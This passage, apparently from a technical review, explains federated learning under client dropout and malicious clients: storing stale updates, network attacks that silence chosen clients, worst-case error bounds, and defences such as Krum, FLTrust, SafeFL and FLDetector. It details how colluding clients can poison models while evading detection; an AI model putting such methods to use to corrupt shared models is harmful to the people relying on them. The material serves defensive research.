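Gu and colleagues' method, called MIFA, lets the server go on without a client while still taking account of its data. The server stores the latest update from every client. When a client is missing, the server uses the stored update in its place:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \,\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} G^i_t$$

Here $N$ is the number of clients, $\eta_t$ is the step size and $G^i_t$ is the latest gradient information from client $i$, whether it arrived in this round or much earlier. The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the model the other way. Each client counts equally in every round, and the server needs no estimate of any client's availability.

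Gu and colleagues tested MIFA on image recognition with 100 clients. Each client had only two classes of image, and clients with certain classes were available less often. Waiting for the selected clients made training slow. Averaging whatever updates arrived was fast at first but left a clear bias on the harder dataset. MIFA was fast and avoided that bias. It was also competitive with weighting by $1/p_i$, even though that method used the exact probabilities.

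MIFA needs an update from every client in the first round, which is realistic for ten hospitals but not for a million phones. The server must also store one update per client, each as large as the model. Gu and colleagues suggest letting each client store its own last update and send only the difference from it, so that the server keeps only the running average. *Overcoming Challenges of Partial Client Participation in Federated Learning* (2025), a review, points out that some devices lack the memory for this. The server also loses part of its client record, because it no longer has the individual updates.

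MIFA's guarantee depends on clients coming back. For the simplest class of models, no client may be absent for longer than a fixed number of rounds plus a small fraction, at most one fortieth, of the rounds so far. This condition excludes any client that leaves for good, though Gu and colleagues call it very mild.

For example, suppose two clients have the errors $\frac{1}{2}w^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, so their gradients are $w$ and $w - 1$, and the best compromise is again 0.5. Both take part in the first round, at $w = 0$, and the server stores their gradients, 0 and −1. If the second client then drops out, the server keeps adding its stored −1 to the first client's fresh gradient $w$. The sum is zero only at $w = 1$, so the model settles at the value that minimises the absent client's error. Ignoring the absent client would have taken the model to 0, which is just as far from 0.5.

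The same rule would repeat a poisoned update in every round until the client that sent it returned, so a malicious client could send one bad update and then stop responding.

*Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* proposes FedSWE, a newer method intended to use less memory and computation. It helps returning clients catch up on the work they missed and smooths the global updates over several rounds. Neither the server nor the clients need information about the pattern of availability.

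### Choosing whom to silence

An attacker who doesn't control any clients can still make them disappear by blocking traffic between them and the server, for example by jamming a wireless signal or taking over a router. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of attack in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*. Their attacker wants the model to fail on one class while its overall accuracy stays high.

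The attacker first needs to find the clients whose updates improve the model on that class. It joins the training as an ordinary client, receives each new global model, and tests it on its own examples of the class. If the traffic is unencrypted, the attacker can also test each client's update. If the traffic is encrypted, it can see only which clients took part in each round, so it credits any improvement to all of them. Averaging this credit over many rounds helps identify the useful clients. In a test on sorting encyclopedia articles by subject, 15 of 60 clients had the target class, and an attacker correctly identified about 12 of them after 70 rounds of encrypted traffic.

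Blocking five well-chosen clients reduced accuracy on one class of articles from 87% to 17%, but overall accuracy only from 96% to 91%. The harm depended on which clients were blocked. In another test on the same dataset, blocking five random clients left accuracy on the target class at 54%, compared with 53% without an attack. Blocking five that the attacker had identified from encrypted traffic reduced it to 6%.

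Severi and colleagues' defence uses the attacker's own method. The server works out which clients help with the class it wants to protect and doubles their chance of selection. With 15 such clients among 60, they would fill half the places in a round instead of a quarter. The defence worked even with secure aggregation, when the server could see only combined updates:

| Who can see individual updates | Target class after the attack | Target class with the defence | All classes after the attack |
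|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and server | 17% | 96% | 91% |
| Server only | 22% | 97% | 92% |
| Neither | 32% | 96% | 92% |

The defended model did better than the original 87% because the class was under-represented to begin with, so part of the gain is unrelated to the attack. The server also needs test examples of the class and must know in advance which class to protect. The defence relies on the ten useful clients that the attacker left alone, and inviting useful clients more often would achieve nothing if the attacker blocked all 15.

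The drop from 87% to 17% was also among the largest in the study. In a test on pictures of clothing, blocking five of the 15 useful clients reduced accuracy on one class only from 95% to 93%. But blocking clients also works well in combination with poisoning. When five malicious clients sent poisoned updates during the attack on the article classifier, accuracy on the target class fell to 0%. On its own, changing the selection raised it to 3%, and limiting the size of each update left it at 0%. Together, the two defences brought it back to 94%. Blocking honest clients also increases the malicious share of those that remain.

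The attacker in *DropFL*, by Qian, Shen and colleagues, has less freedom. It can silence only a limited set of clients, whose upload connections it controls. It can silence them always, at random, or in order of Shapley value, most valuable first. On image recognition with strongly non-IID data, the Shapley attack reduced overall accuracy from 47.8% to 44.5%. On a simpler task, random and Shapley dropout also increased the number of rounds needed to reach 90% accuracy.

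Qian and colleagues' loss of 3.3 percentage points is in accuracy over all classes, whereas the 70-point loss in Severi and colleagues' test is in accuracy on the single class attacked. Accuracy over all classes fell by only 5 points in that test.

### The error that no server can avoid

These experiments show what particular attacks did to particular defences. Su, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Federated Learning in the Presence of Adversarial Client Unavailability*, proved how much damage silence can do against any defence. In their model, the server picks clients at random in each round, and an adversary then decides which of them will stay silent. The adversary knows everything that has happened so far, including the data that each client has just drawn for training. The result uses these quantities:

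- $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of a round's data that the adversary may silence. If the server picks ten clients with equal amounts of data and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the adversary may silence two.
- $F(\theta)$ is the overall error of a model with parameters $\theta$. It is the average of the clients' own errors $F_i(\theta)$ with weights $w_i$. Its gradient $\nabla F(\theta)$ is zero at the best model.
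- $G$ measures how much the clients differ. It satisfies $\sum_i w_i \|\nabla F_i(\theta)\|^2 \le B^2 \|\nabla F(\theta)\|^2 + G^2$, where $B \ge 1$ is a second constant. When the overall gradient is zero, $G^2$ therefore limits the average squared gradient of the individual clients. If all clients have the same distribution of data, $G$ is 0.
- $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the noise in the clients' gradients, which arises because each client trains on a random sample.

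Su and colleagues measure the failure of the final model $\hat\theta$ by $R(\hat\theta) = \|\nabla F(\hat\theta)\|^2$, the squared length of the gradient that remains. (For strongly convex errors, which have a single minimum $\theta^*$ and curve upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$, they use $\mu^2\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ instead.) For the best possible algorithm, facing the worst adversary $A$ and the worst data among $M$ clients,

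$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\ \sup_{A}\ \sup_{F_1,\dots,F_M} \mathbb{E}\,[R(\hat\theta)] \asymp \varepsilon\,(G^2 + \sigma^2)$$

The symbol $\asymp$ means that the two sides are equal up to constant factors.

The reason is that the server cannot distinguish two situations. In the first, all clients have the same gradient $g$. In the second, a share $\varepsilon$ of them have the gradient $g + u$, and the rest have $g$. If the adversary silences a share $\varepsilon$ of clients in every round, choosing those with gradient $g + u$ in the second situation, the server receives identical updates in both and must produce the same model. But the overall gradient at that model is $g$ in the first situation and $g + \varepsilon u$ in the second. These differ by $\varepsilon u$, so at least one of them has length $\varepsilon\|u\|/2$ or more.

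The limit $G$ on the clients' differences still allows $\|u\|^2$ to be as large as $G^2/(\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon))$. The squared gradient that remains can therefore be at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\|u\|^2}{4} = \frac{\varepsilon\,G^2}{4(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With $G = 1$, the remaining gradient has a length of about 0.10 when 4% of the data is silenced and about 0.05 when 1% is silenced. Cutting the silenced share to a quarter only halves the length, because a smaller group can differ more from the rest without exceeding the limit.

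The $\sigma^2$ term appears even if all clients' data come from the same distribution. In each round, the adversary looks at the samples the clients have just drawn and silences the clients whose gradients point in a direction it wants to suppress. Random noise would normally average out over many rounds, but the adversary removes the same part of it every time, which Su and colleagues call selection bias. The limit therefore holds even for an infinite number of rounds.

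A simple version of federated averaging reaches this limit up to a constant factor, without knowing $\varepsilon$, as long as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,B$ is below 0.8. In this version, the server counts a silent client's update as zero instead of dividing by the number of clients that answered. MIFA can do better in theory because its guarantee assumes that every client keeps coming back, whereas Su and colleagues' adversary can silence the same client permanently.

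They also tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. The server picked ten in each round, and the adversary silenced eight of them. Their version of federated averaging did best, MIFA came between it and ordinary averaging, and several robust aggregation rules did much worse than their version. The test used $\varepsilon = 0.8$, but their guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to be below 0.64 even when $B$ is 1, its smallest value. The results are therefore evidence about behaviour in an extreme case and don't confirm the theorem.

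### Silence as a restricted Byzantine fault

A Byzantine client may send any update or none. Su and colleagues split a full Byzantine attack into two parts, choosing which clients fail and making those clients send false values. Their adversary can only choose which clients fail, so every update that reaches the server is honest, but together the updates no longer represent all the clients.

Suppose ten clients send the updates 1 through 10, which average 5.5. An adversary that blocks one client's update can move the average no lower than 5 and no higher than 6. If it could instead change that update to any value, it could produce any average it liked.

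A defence against lying clients may not cover silent ones, because the existing guarantees often rest on assumptions that do not hold here. Some require IID data, and others assume that the same clients are faulty throughout, whereas Su and colleagues' adversary can choose different ones in every round. Robust aggregation is also designed to detect suspicious values among the updates that arrive, but a silent client sends no update.

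The theorem concerns the model's overall error, so the model can still do badly for some groups of users when $\varepsilon(G^2 + \sigma^2)$ is low. Severi and colleagues' attacker silenced five of 60 clients, about 8%, and the model still classified 91% of all articles correctly but misclassified most of one class.

### What a record of absences shows

A record of absences can show that a client's silence is unusual. Suppose Severi and colleagues' attacker starts blocking clients at round 30 of 300, and the server keeps picking ten of 60 clients at random each round. Each victim gets about 45 more invitations and misses them all. If clients normally missed 10% of their invitations, independently each time, the probability of missing 45 in a row would be $10^{-45}$. But a hospital whose computer broke down at round 30 would have the same record.

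An attacker can also drop out at random, which Qian and colleagues included because it is harder to detect than permanent silence. Over 45 invitations, a client that misses 10% will be absent about 4 or 5 times, and one that misses 30% about 13 or 14 times, so a long record usually separates them. The record doesn't explain the difference, because some honest clients are less reliable than others, like the many rarely available phones in Behfar and Mortier's data. A phone that takes part only once has no pattern to examine.

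Absences look more suspicious if they mostly affect the clients that contribute most to one class, but this can also happen without an attack, since the slowest phones in Meta's system often had the most data. In the construction that Su and colleagues use for the $\sigma^2$ term, the adversary silences a different set of clients in each round, according to the data they have just drawn. Those sets are uniformly random, so the absences look exactly like random failures however long the record is, and only the missing updates would reveal the attack.

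Even clear evidence of an attack doesn't show that the silent client is responsible. If the client's log is accurate and shows that it sent its update, the problem may lie in the network. In the attack that Severi and colleagues studied, the victims were honest clients whose data the model badly needed. A server that invites clients less often after repeated silence, as Behfar and Mortier's AW-PSP does, would help the attacker keep those data out of the model.

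## Can a dishonest update be recognised within a single round?

A server can often recognise a dishonest update in a single round if the update is much longer than the others or points the opposite way. Malicious clients that coordinate to keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones are much harder to recognise, and they can still harm the model. The server can't reliably find them by comparing a round's updates only with one another.

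### Limiting the damage or naming the sender

The server can limit the influence of bad updates without deciding who sent them (robust aggregation), or it can flag particular clients and leave their updates out (Byzantine detection). *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists these as separate families of defence.

A server that only limits influence may bear some of the attacker's cost in every round, because the malicious clients are still there in the next one. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, work out the least this can cost in the worst case. Let $n$ clients send the updates $g_1, \dots, g_n$, of which at most $f$ are malicious, and let $F$ be the aggregation rule. The honest clients could be any group $S$ of $n-f$ clients, with average update $\bar g_S$. The rule's robustness coefficient is its largest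 possible squared error, relative to the spread of the honest updates:

$$\kappa^* = \sup_{g_1,\dots,g_n,\,S} \frac{\|F(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g_S\|^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|g_i - \bar g_S\|^2}$$

For every rule, $\kappa^*$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$.

For example, suppose eight clients send 0, two send 1, and at most two are malicious. If the eight are the honest ones, they agree exactly, so a robust rule must return 0. But if the two that sent 1 are honest and two of the eight are malicious, the honest average is 2/8 = 0.25, and the rule has a squared error of 0.0625. That is a third of the variance of the honest updates, 0.1875, and no rule can guarantee a smaller fraction for $n = 10$ and $f = 2$. With 30 malicious clients among 100, the minimum fraction is three quarters.

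*Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) argues for removing malicious clients instead. It shows that, for a linear model, the expected damage is proportional to the malicious clients' share of the total weight, so excluding them eliminates the damage. Mistakenly excluding an update for one round does less harm than mistakenly expelling the client, but if the client is malicious, the server has to catch it again in the next round.

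### Length and direction

An update is a long list of numbers, so it has a length, or norm, $\|g_i\|$. The server can set a limit $\tau$ and multiply each update by $\min(1, \tau/\|g_i\|)$, which shortens any that exceed it. If a share $\beta$ of equally weighted clients are malicious, together they can add at most $\beta\tau$ in length to the average. This helps against the scaling attack, in which a client enlarges a backdoored update so that averaging does not dilute it. It does not stop a client from reversing the sign of its update, because that leaves the length unchanged.

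A reversed update does stand out by its direction. The server can compare each update with a reference direction $r$ by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_i, r) = \frac{\langle g_i, r\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|r\|}$$

The cosine similarity between a client's update and a reference update is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The reference has to come from a source the server trusts, such as its own data, because attackers influence the average of the clients' updates.

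In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) recommend a loose threshold of 0 for the cosine, since a strict one would reject many honest clients. A very long update just inside the threshold can still do damage, so they also limit length. Their second filter combines direction and length by giving each update the score $-\langle g_i, \nabla f_0\rangle - \rho\|g_i\|^2$, where $f_0$ is the model's error on the server's data and $\rho$ sets the penalty for length. The first term estimates how much the update would reduce that error. The server drops the lowest-scoring half of the updates.

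### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

For each model parameter, the coordinate-wise median uses the middle one of the $n$ values that the clients sent. The trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest of these values and averages the remaining $n - 2k$. It is robust only if $k$ is at least the number of malicious clients.

Krum compares whole updates. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) first considers choosing the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two colluding clients can defeat that rule if one sends an extreme update, which won't be chosen but moves the centre towards the other's update. Suppose five honest clients send 1, one malicious client sends 13 and its accomplice sends 3. The total for the accomplice is 5 × 4 + 100 = 120, and for each honest client it is 144 + 4 = 148, so the rule chooses 3.

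Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates. It scores each update by its squared distances to only its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, the set $N_i$, and uses the update with the lowest score as the global update:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|g_i - g_j\|^2$$

In this example, there are five clients and at most one is malicious, so each update has two neighbours. The honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, which average 1.1, and the malicious client sends 10.

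| Update | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.5 and 1.1 | 72.25 + 79.21 = 151.46 |

Krum selects 1.0. The median is 1.1, the trimmed mean with $k = 1$ is 1.2, and the plain average is 2.88.

If the malicious client instead sends 0.85, its nearest neighbours are 0.8 and 1.0. Its score of 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025 is the lowest of the five, so Krum selects the malicious update. The honest client that sent 1.5 has the highest score, 0.41. The plain average is now 1.05, which is closer to the honest clients' average than the median (1.0), the trimmed mean (0.98) or Krum's result (0.85) is.

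Krum can therefore choose a malicious update even when it works as intended. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee limits how far such an update can be from the true gradient, provided that $2f + 2 < n$, that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, and that their spread is small compared with the gradient. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the guarantee requires the gradient to be more than 36 times as long as a typical honest client's deviation from it.

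*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a different kind of guarantee for a variant of Krum that counts one more neighbour. The guarantee holds whenever fewer than half the clients are malicious, and $\kappa^*$ is at most $6(n-f)/(n-2f)$. Bareilles and colleagues lowered the constant 6 to about 5.8 and gave the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. With 10 malicious clients among 100, $\kappa^*$ is between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum when it averages 90 updates. No rule can have a $\kappa^*$ below 0.125 in this setting.

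Clustering also relies only on the clients' updates. The server groups similar updates and treats the largest group as honest. FLAME, for example, discards updates that its clustering algorithm marks as suspicious, limits the size of the rest and adds random noise to their average. All such methods assume that honest updates resemble one another, so they may discard honest updates from a hospital with unusual data.

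### Trusted data on the server

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server about 100 clean training examples of its own. In each round, it trains on them just as a client would and obtains a reference update $g_0$. Each client's update gets a trust score, which is its cosine with $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales all updates to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, weighted by trust:

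$$T_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

When 60% of clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust, a model trained with FLTrust misclassified 4% of handwritten digits, the same error rate as plain averaging without an attack. FLTrust's theoretical guarantee allows any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that every client's data and the server's examples come from the same distribution, which excludes non-IID data.

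FLTrust excludes updates that point in the opposite direction to the server's own update, but updates that point only partly away from it can still skew the result. Suppose 60 honest clients send updates in exactly the same direction as the server's, and 40 malicious clients all send the same update at 45 degrees to it. Each malicious client gets a trust score of 0.71, and the global update ends up about 14 degrees off course, compared with 18 degrees under plain averaging of updates of equal length.

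Mai and colleagues tested what happens when the server's data are imperfect. For CIFAR-10, their server had 900 photos from another collection, which lacked one of the ten classes. A model trained on these photos alone reached at most about 22% accuracy. In each round, the server sampled 20 of 1,000 clients, filtered their updates, and combined the remaining ones by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. In some tests, the server also trained the global model on its own photos.

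| CIFAR-10 accuracy | No filter | Cosine filter | Loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients, no server training | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| 30% malicious, no server training | 66% | 43% | 57% |
| 30% malicious, light server training | 66% | 67% | 70% |
| 60% malicious, light server training | 9% | 11% | 54% |

Without server training, the filters made the model worse. Mai and colleagues suggest that the filters removed honest updates that the geometric median needed, since the median can already tolerate almost half the updates being malicious. With server training, the loss filter helped even when most clients were malicious.

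An honest majority among all clients doesn't guarantee one in every round. If 30% of 1,000 clients are malicious and the server samples 20 each round, malicious clients will be the majority in about 25 rounds out of 1,500. If 40% are malicious, this happens in about one round in eight.

### Reconstruction error

Li and colleagues use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. It reconstructs familiar kinds of input well and unfamiliar ones badly. The server first trains the same kind of model on public data, saves the model's parameters after each step, and trains the autoencoder on a random sample of those parameters. In each round, it then calculates every client's reconstruction error,

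$$e_i = \|x_i - \hat x_i\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is the sampled part of the client's update and $\hat x_i$ is the reconstruction. The server excludes every client whose error is above the round's mean.

In tests with 20 to 50 attackers among 100 clients, F1 scores were 0.97 to 1.00 against added noise and reversed signs, and 0.87 to 1.00 against backdoors. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of malicious clients caught, and 1 is perfect. The "public" data were the test sets of the same three datasets that the clients trained on, which probably made the task easier than data from elsewhere would have.

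Using the mean error as the threshold also means that, unless all the errors are equal, the server excludes at least one client even when all are honest. Li and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy very little, and they argue that attackers can't plan around a threshold that the server sets only after all updates have arrived. But colluding clients may be able to evade the threshold without knowing its value. If eight honest clients have an error of 1 and two malicious ones have an error of 3, the mean is 1.4 and the server excludes both malicious clients. If one of them raises its error to 100, the mean becomes 11.1 and the server excludes only that client.

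### SafeFL's synthetic data

A server without trusted or public data can try to make its own. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose SafeFL, which makes test data from past global models but keeps no record of individual clients.

In the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models, averages the largest cluster and saves each resulting global model. It then creates 100 synthetic examples, with inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and improves them by repeating these steps thousands of times:

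1. Pick a saved model $w^a$ at random, along with the model $w^{a+15}$ from 15 rounds later.
2. Train a copy of $w^a$ on the synthetic examples for 15 steps to obtain $\hat w$.
3. Change $X$ and $Y$ slightly to reduce $\|\hat w - w^{a+15}\|^2$.

The examples only have to change a model in roughly the way that the clients' real data did, so they need not look like real photos. From then on, the server tests each client's model on them in every round and calculates a loss $l_i$, which measures the model's error. Dou and colleagues expect malicious models to have higher losses.

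SafeFL has two rules for deciding which losses are too high. The median-loss rule keeps the clients whose loss is no higher than the median and weights each in proportion to $1/l_i$. As printed, the formula divides by the sum of $1/l_j$ over all clients, including rejected ones, so the weights add up to less than 1 and the averaged model shrinks. Dividing by the sum over the accepted clients would fix this. The clustering rule groups clients by loss, keeps the largest group and takes an unweighted average of its models.

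Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on five image datasets. By default, 30% of the clients were malicious and attacked in every round. SafeFL's clustering variant classified 94% to 100% of clients correctly in the main tests. On CIFAR-10, it made no mistakes against three attacks when each was used alone. Against an attacker that knew the defence and every client's model, it was 95% accurate.

The paper appears to have swapped its columns for false positive and false negative rates. For that last test, it gives a false positive rate of 3% and a false negative rate of 6%, which would make the accuracy 96% with 30% malicious clients. Swapping the two gives the reported 95% and also reconciles other rows. SafeFL therefore probably missed 3% of the malicious clients and wrongly flagged 6% of the honest ones. At those rates, if only one client in 100 were malicious, there would be about six false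 flags for every correct one.

The figures for the median-loss rule are harder to explain. Dou and colleagues report 90% accuracy under one attack on CIFAR-10 and 94% without an attack. But unless losses are tied, the rule flags about half the clients in every round. With 30 malicious clients among 100, it must wrongly flag at least 20 honest ones, so its accuracy cannot exceed 80%. With no malicious clients, its accuracy should be about 50%.

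The clustering variant also depends on its settings. Against one combined attack, its accuracy rose from 72% with 10 synthetic examples to 98% with 150. Against a different attack, replacing the second clustering algorithm with another reduced accuracy from 100% to 70%.

### What each test requires

All these tests need to see individual updates. Their other requirements differ:

| Test | What the server needs | Share of malicious clients |
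|---|---|---|
| Length limit | A suitable limit | No fixed maximum, but harm grows with the share |
| Cosine filter | A trusted reference direction | No fixed maximum |
| Loss filter | Data for the task and a share of updates to drop | No fixed maximum; helped at 60%, but only with server training |
| Median | Only the updates | Less than half |
| Trimmed mean | An upper limit on the number of malicious clients | Less than half |
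| Krum | An upper limit on the number of malicious clients | Just under half, from $2f + 2 < n$ |
| Clustering | A clustering algorithm and its settings | Honest clients must form the largest group |
| FLTrust | About 100 clean examples similar to the clients' data | No fixed maximum; tested up to 60% |
| Autoencoder | Public data for the same task | No stated maximum; tested up to 50% |
| SafeFL | Global models from the first 25 or 30 rounds | A minority; tested up to 40% |

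### Colluders within the normal spread

Zhang and colleagues note that attackers may give their updates the same distribution as honest ones to avoid detection. Suppose that, for each parameter, 80 honest clients send values from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Another 20 clients agree to send −0.9. About 16% of honest values are even lower, so −0.9 isn't suspicious. But the average of all 100 values falls from 0.1 to −0.1, which moves the model in the opposite direction.

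The median and the trimmed mean with $k = 20$ do worse, at about −0.2. They discard the highest honest values, which would have offset some of the colluders' effect.

Looking at all the parameters together doesn't necessarily help. If there are $d$ parameters, an honest update is typically about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from the honest average, with random deviations on each parameter. A colluder's update is one standard deviation too low on every parameter, which puts it just as far away, and it is only about 10% shorter than an honest one.

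Krum selects a colluder's update because the colluders' updates are close to one another. The squared distance between two colluders' updates is 0, while the distance from an honest update to any other update is about $2d$. With 78 neighbours each, honest clients score about $156d$. A colluder has 19 other colluders at distance 0 and 59 honest neighbours, so its score is lower, about $118d$, and Krum selects it. Small random differences between the colluders' updates would disguise the copying without changing the outcome.

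An attacker that knows the aggregation rule can do more damage. Cao and colleagues tested attacks tailored to a given rule, which search for the updates that push the combined update furthest in the wrong direction. One designed for Krum raised the error on handwritten digits from 10% to 90%. In Dou and colleagues' tests, an attack designed for the trimmed mean reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70% to 23%.

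Trusted data would expose the colluders that send −0.9, because they push directly against the correct direction. They could push sideways instead, as in the FLTrust example. SafeFL's clustering variant classified every client correctly on CIFAR-10 against "A little is enough", an attack that uses small changes to avoid detection. But SafeFL's synthetic data depend on the first rounds, when it relies on clustering alone. Colluders that go undetected in those rounds can influence the data the server later uses to test them.

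Without such outside information, the server cannot determine whether the malicious clients are among the eight that sent 0 or the two that sent 1, because the ten numbers would be the same in either case. Past rounds can provide further evidence. FLDetector uses them by comparing each client's update with a prediction based on that client's earlier updates.

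## What does a record over many rounds add?

A record over many rounds can expose a client that pushes the model slightly in the same direction every time, even if no single update looks unusual. It is weaker against clients that attack only now and then. It also can't correct a test that makes the same mistake in every round.

### Small pushes add up

The earlier colluders send −0.9, while honest values have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single round doesn't expose them, but the server can add up each client's values over 25 rounds. Honest totals then have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 5, since independent deviations partly cancel and the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. A colluder's total is −22.5, five standard deviations below the honest mean. The colluders could hide by pushing in a different direction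 each round, but their pushes would then largely cancel in the model too.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a server needs some memory to stop such attacks. Their result covers every rule that gives the same output when someone shuffles the updates among the clients within each round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all rules of this kind. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the final error stays at least of the order of

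$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients, and $\sigma^2$ and $\mu$ are again the noise in honest updates and the curvature of the error. More rounds don't help, even if all honest clients have IID data.

Their remedy is for each client to send a running average of its own gradients instead of the latest one. Averaging shrinks the noise in honest clients' gradients, so attackers can deviate less without being noticed. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) keeps the record on the server instead. Its method, SafeguardSGD, sums each client's gradients over a short and a long window. It picks a typical sum, one close to those of more than half the clients, and permanently removes any client whose sum is too far from it. The permitted distance grows with the square root of the window length, as the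 noise in an honest client's sum does. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) had already removed clients for accumulated deviations in simpler, convex problems.

SafeguardSGD tolerates any share of malicious clients below half and, with high probability, never removes an honest one. That guarantee assumes all honest clients draw data from the same distribution. With non-IID data, an honest hospital's sum can drift from the others' as steadily as a colluder's.

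All these methods also need the attackers to be the same clients in every round. If different clients can be malicious in each round, Karimireddy and colleagues' limit applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) shows this with three clients that take turns attacking. A client's running average still contains part of its old attack after it returns to honest work, so the attacks can corrupt all three averages and therefore their median. In the experiment, training drifted away from the best model, and stronger attacks made it drift further.

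### How FLDetector predicts an update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, compare each client with its own past. An honest client's data stay the same, so its update should change only because the global model has changed, and the server can predict roughly by how much. In FLDetector, the update from client $i$ in round $t$ is a gradient, $g_i^t$, and the server moves the model in the opposite direction. Each round has these steps:

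1. The server predicts every client's update from its previous one:

$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t (w_t - w_{t-1})$$

2. It measures the gap between prediction and reality, $d_i^t = \|\hat g_i^t - g_i^t\|$.
3. It divides each gap by the sum of all clients' gaps, so that a round in which everyone is hard to predict doesn't raise everyone's score.
4. It averages the result over the last $N = 10$ rounds to obtain the client's suspicion score:

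$$s_i^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=0}^{N-1}\frac{d_i^{t-r}}{\sum_j d_j^{t-r}}$$

5. It tests whether the scores form more than one cluster, by comparing how tightly they group with how tightly random numbers would. If they do, it splits the clients into two clusters and classifies the one with the higher average score as malicious.
6. It removes that cluster and restarts training with the remaining clients.

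The matrix $\hat H^t$ is an estimate of the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the model's parameters change. Calculating the Hessian exactly for each client would be hard, so the server estimates one for all clients from the last ten changes in the global model and in the combined update.

For example, suppose three clients train a model with one parameter $w$. A's data are best fit by $w = 4$ and B's by $w = 6$, so their gradients are $w - 4$ and $w - 6$, plus a little noise in the second round. C should send $w - 5$ but reverses the sign. In round 1, $w$ is 0. The server takes the median update, −4, and, with a step size of 0.25, moves $w$ to 1. An honest gradient rises by 1 when $w$ does, so the correct Hessian is 1. This example assumes the server has estimated it correctly.

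| Client | Sent in round 1 | Predicted for round 2 | Sent in round 2 | Gap | Share of all gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −3 | −3.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| B | −6 | −5 | −4.7 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.80 |

If the shares in the next round were 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75, the two-round scores would be 0.14 for A, 0.085 for B and 0.775 for C. The difference between B's data and A's does not count against B, because the prediction starts from B's own last update.

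An honest client with unusual data can still have a large gap, because the server uses the same Hessian to predict every client's gradient. If $w$ rises by 1 and the server predicts that the client's gradient will also rise by 1, but it rises by 3, the client's gap is as large as C's.

The method can also miss a client that mislabels its data once and then trains exactly as instructed. The prediction works for any fixed dataset, including a poisoned one, so this client's gap need not be larger than an honest client's. Zhang and colleagues assume that malicious clients tamper with their updates, and FLDetector checks for the inconsistencies that this causes.

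### FLDetector's results

Zhang and colleagues tested FLDetector on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer). They used 100 clients for each of the first two datasets and 300 for FEMNIST. In the main tests, 28% of the clients were malicious, every client took part in every round, and detection started at round 50 because the early rounds were unstable.

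The text gives the number of malicious clients in the FEMNIST experiments as 84, or 28% of the 300 clients, but the caption of the results gives it as 28. The results fit 84. In one test, FLDetector caught every malicious client and wrongly flagged 11% of honest ones. Its accuracy would then be 92% with 84 malicious clients, which matches the reported figure, but 90% with 28.

On FEMNIST, FLDetector caught every malicious client under all four attacks, and its false positive rate ranged from 0 to 20%. At 20%, the server would expel about 43 honest writers. Results on the other datasets were more mixed:

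| Dataset and aggregation rule | Attack | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, median | All four | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, plain average | Enlarged backdoor update | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, median | Untargeted | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, median | "A little is enough" | 15% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, plain average | "A little is enough" | 14% | 36% |
| MNIST, plain average | Enlarged backdoor update | 22% | 11% |

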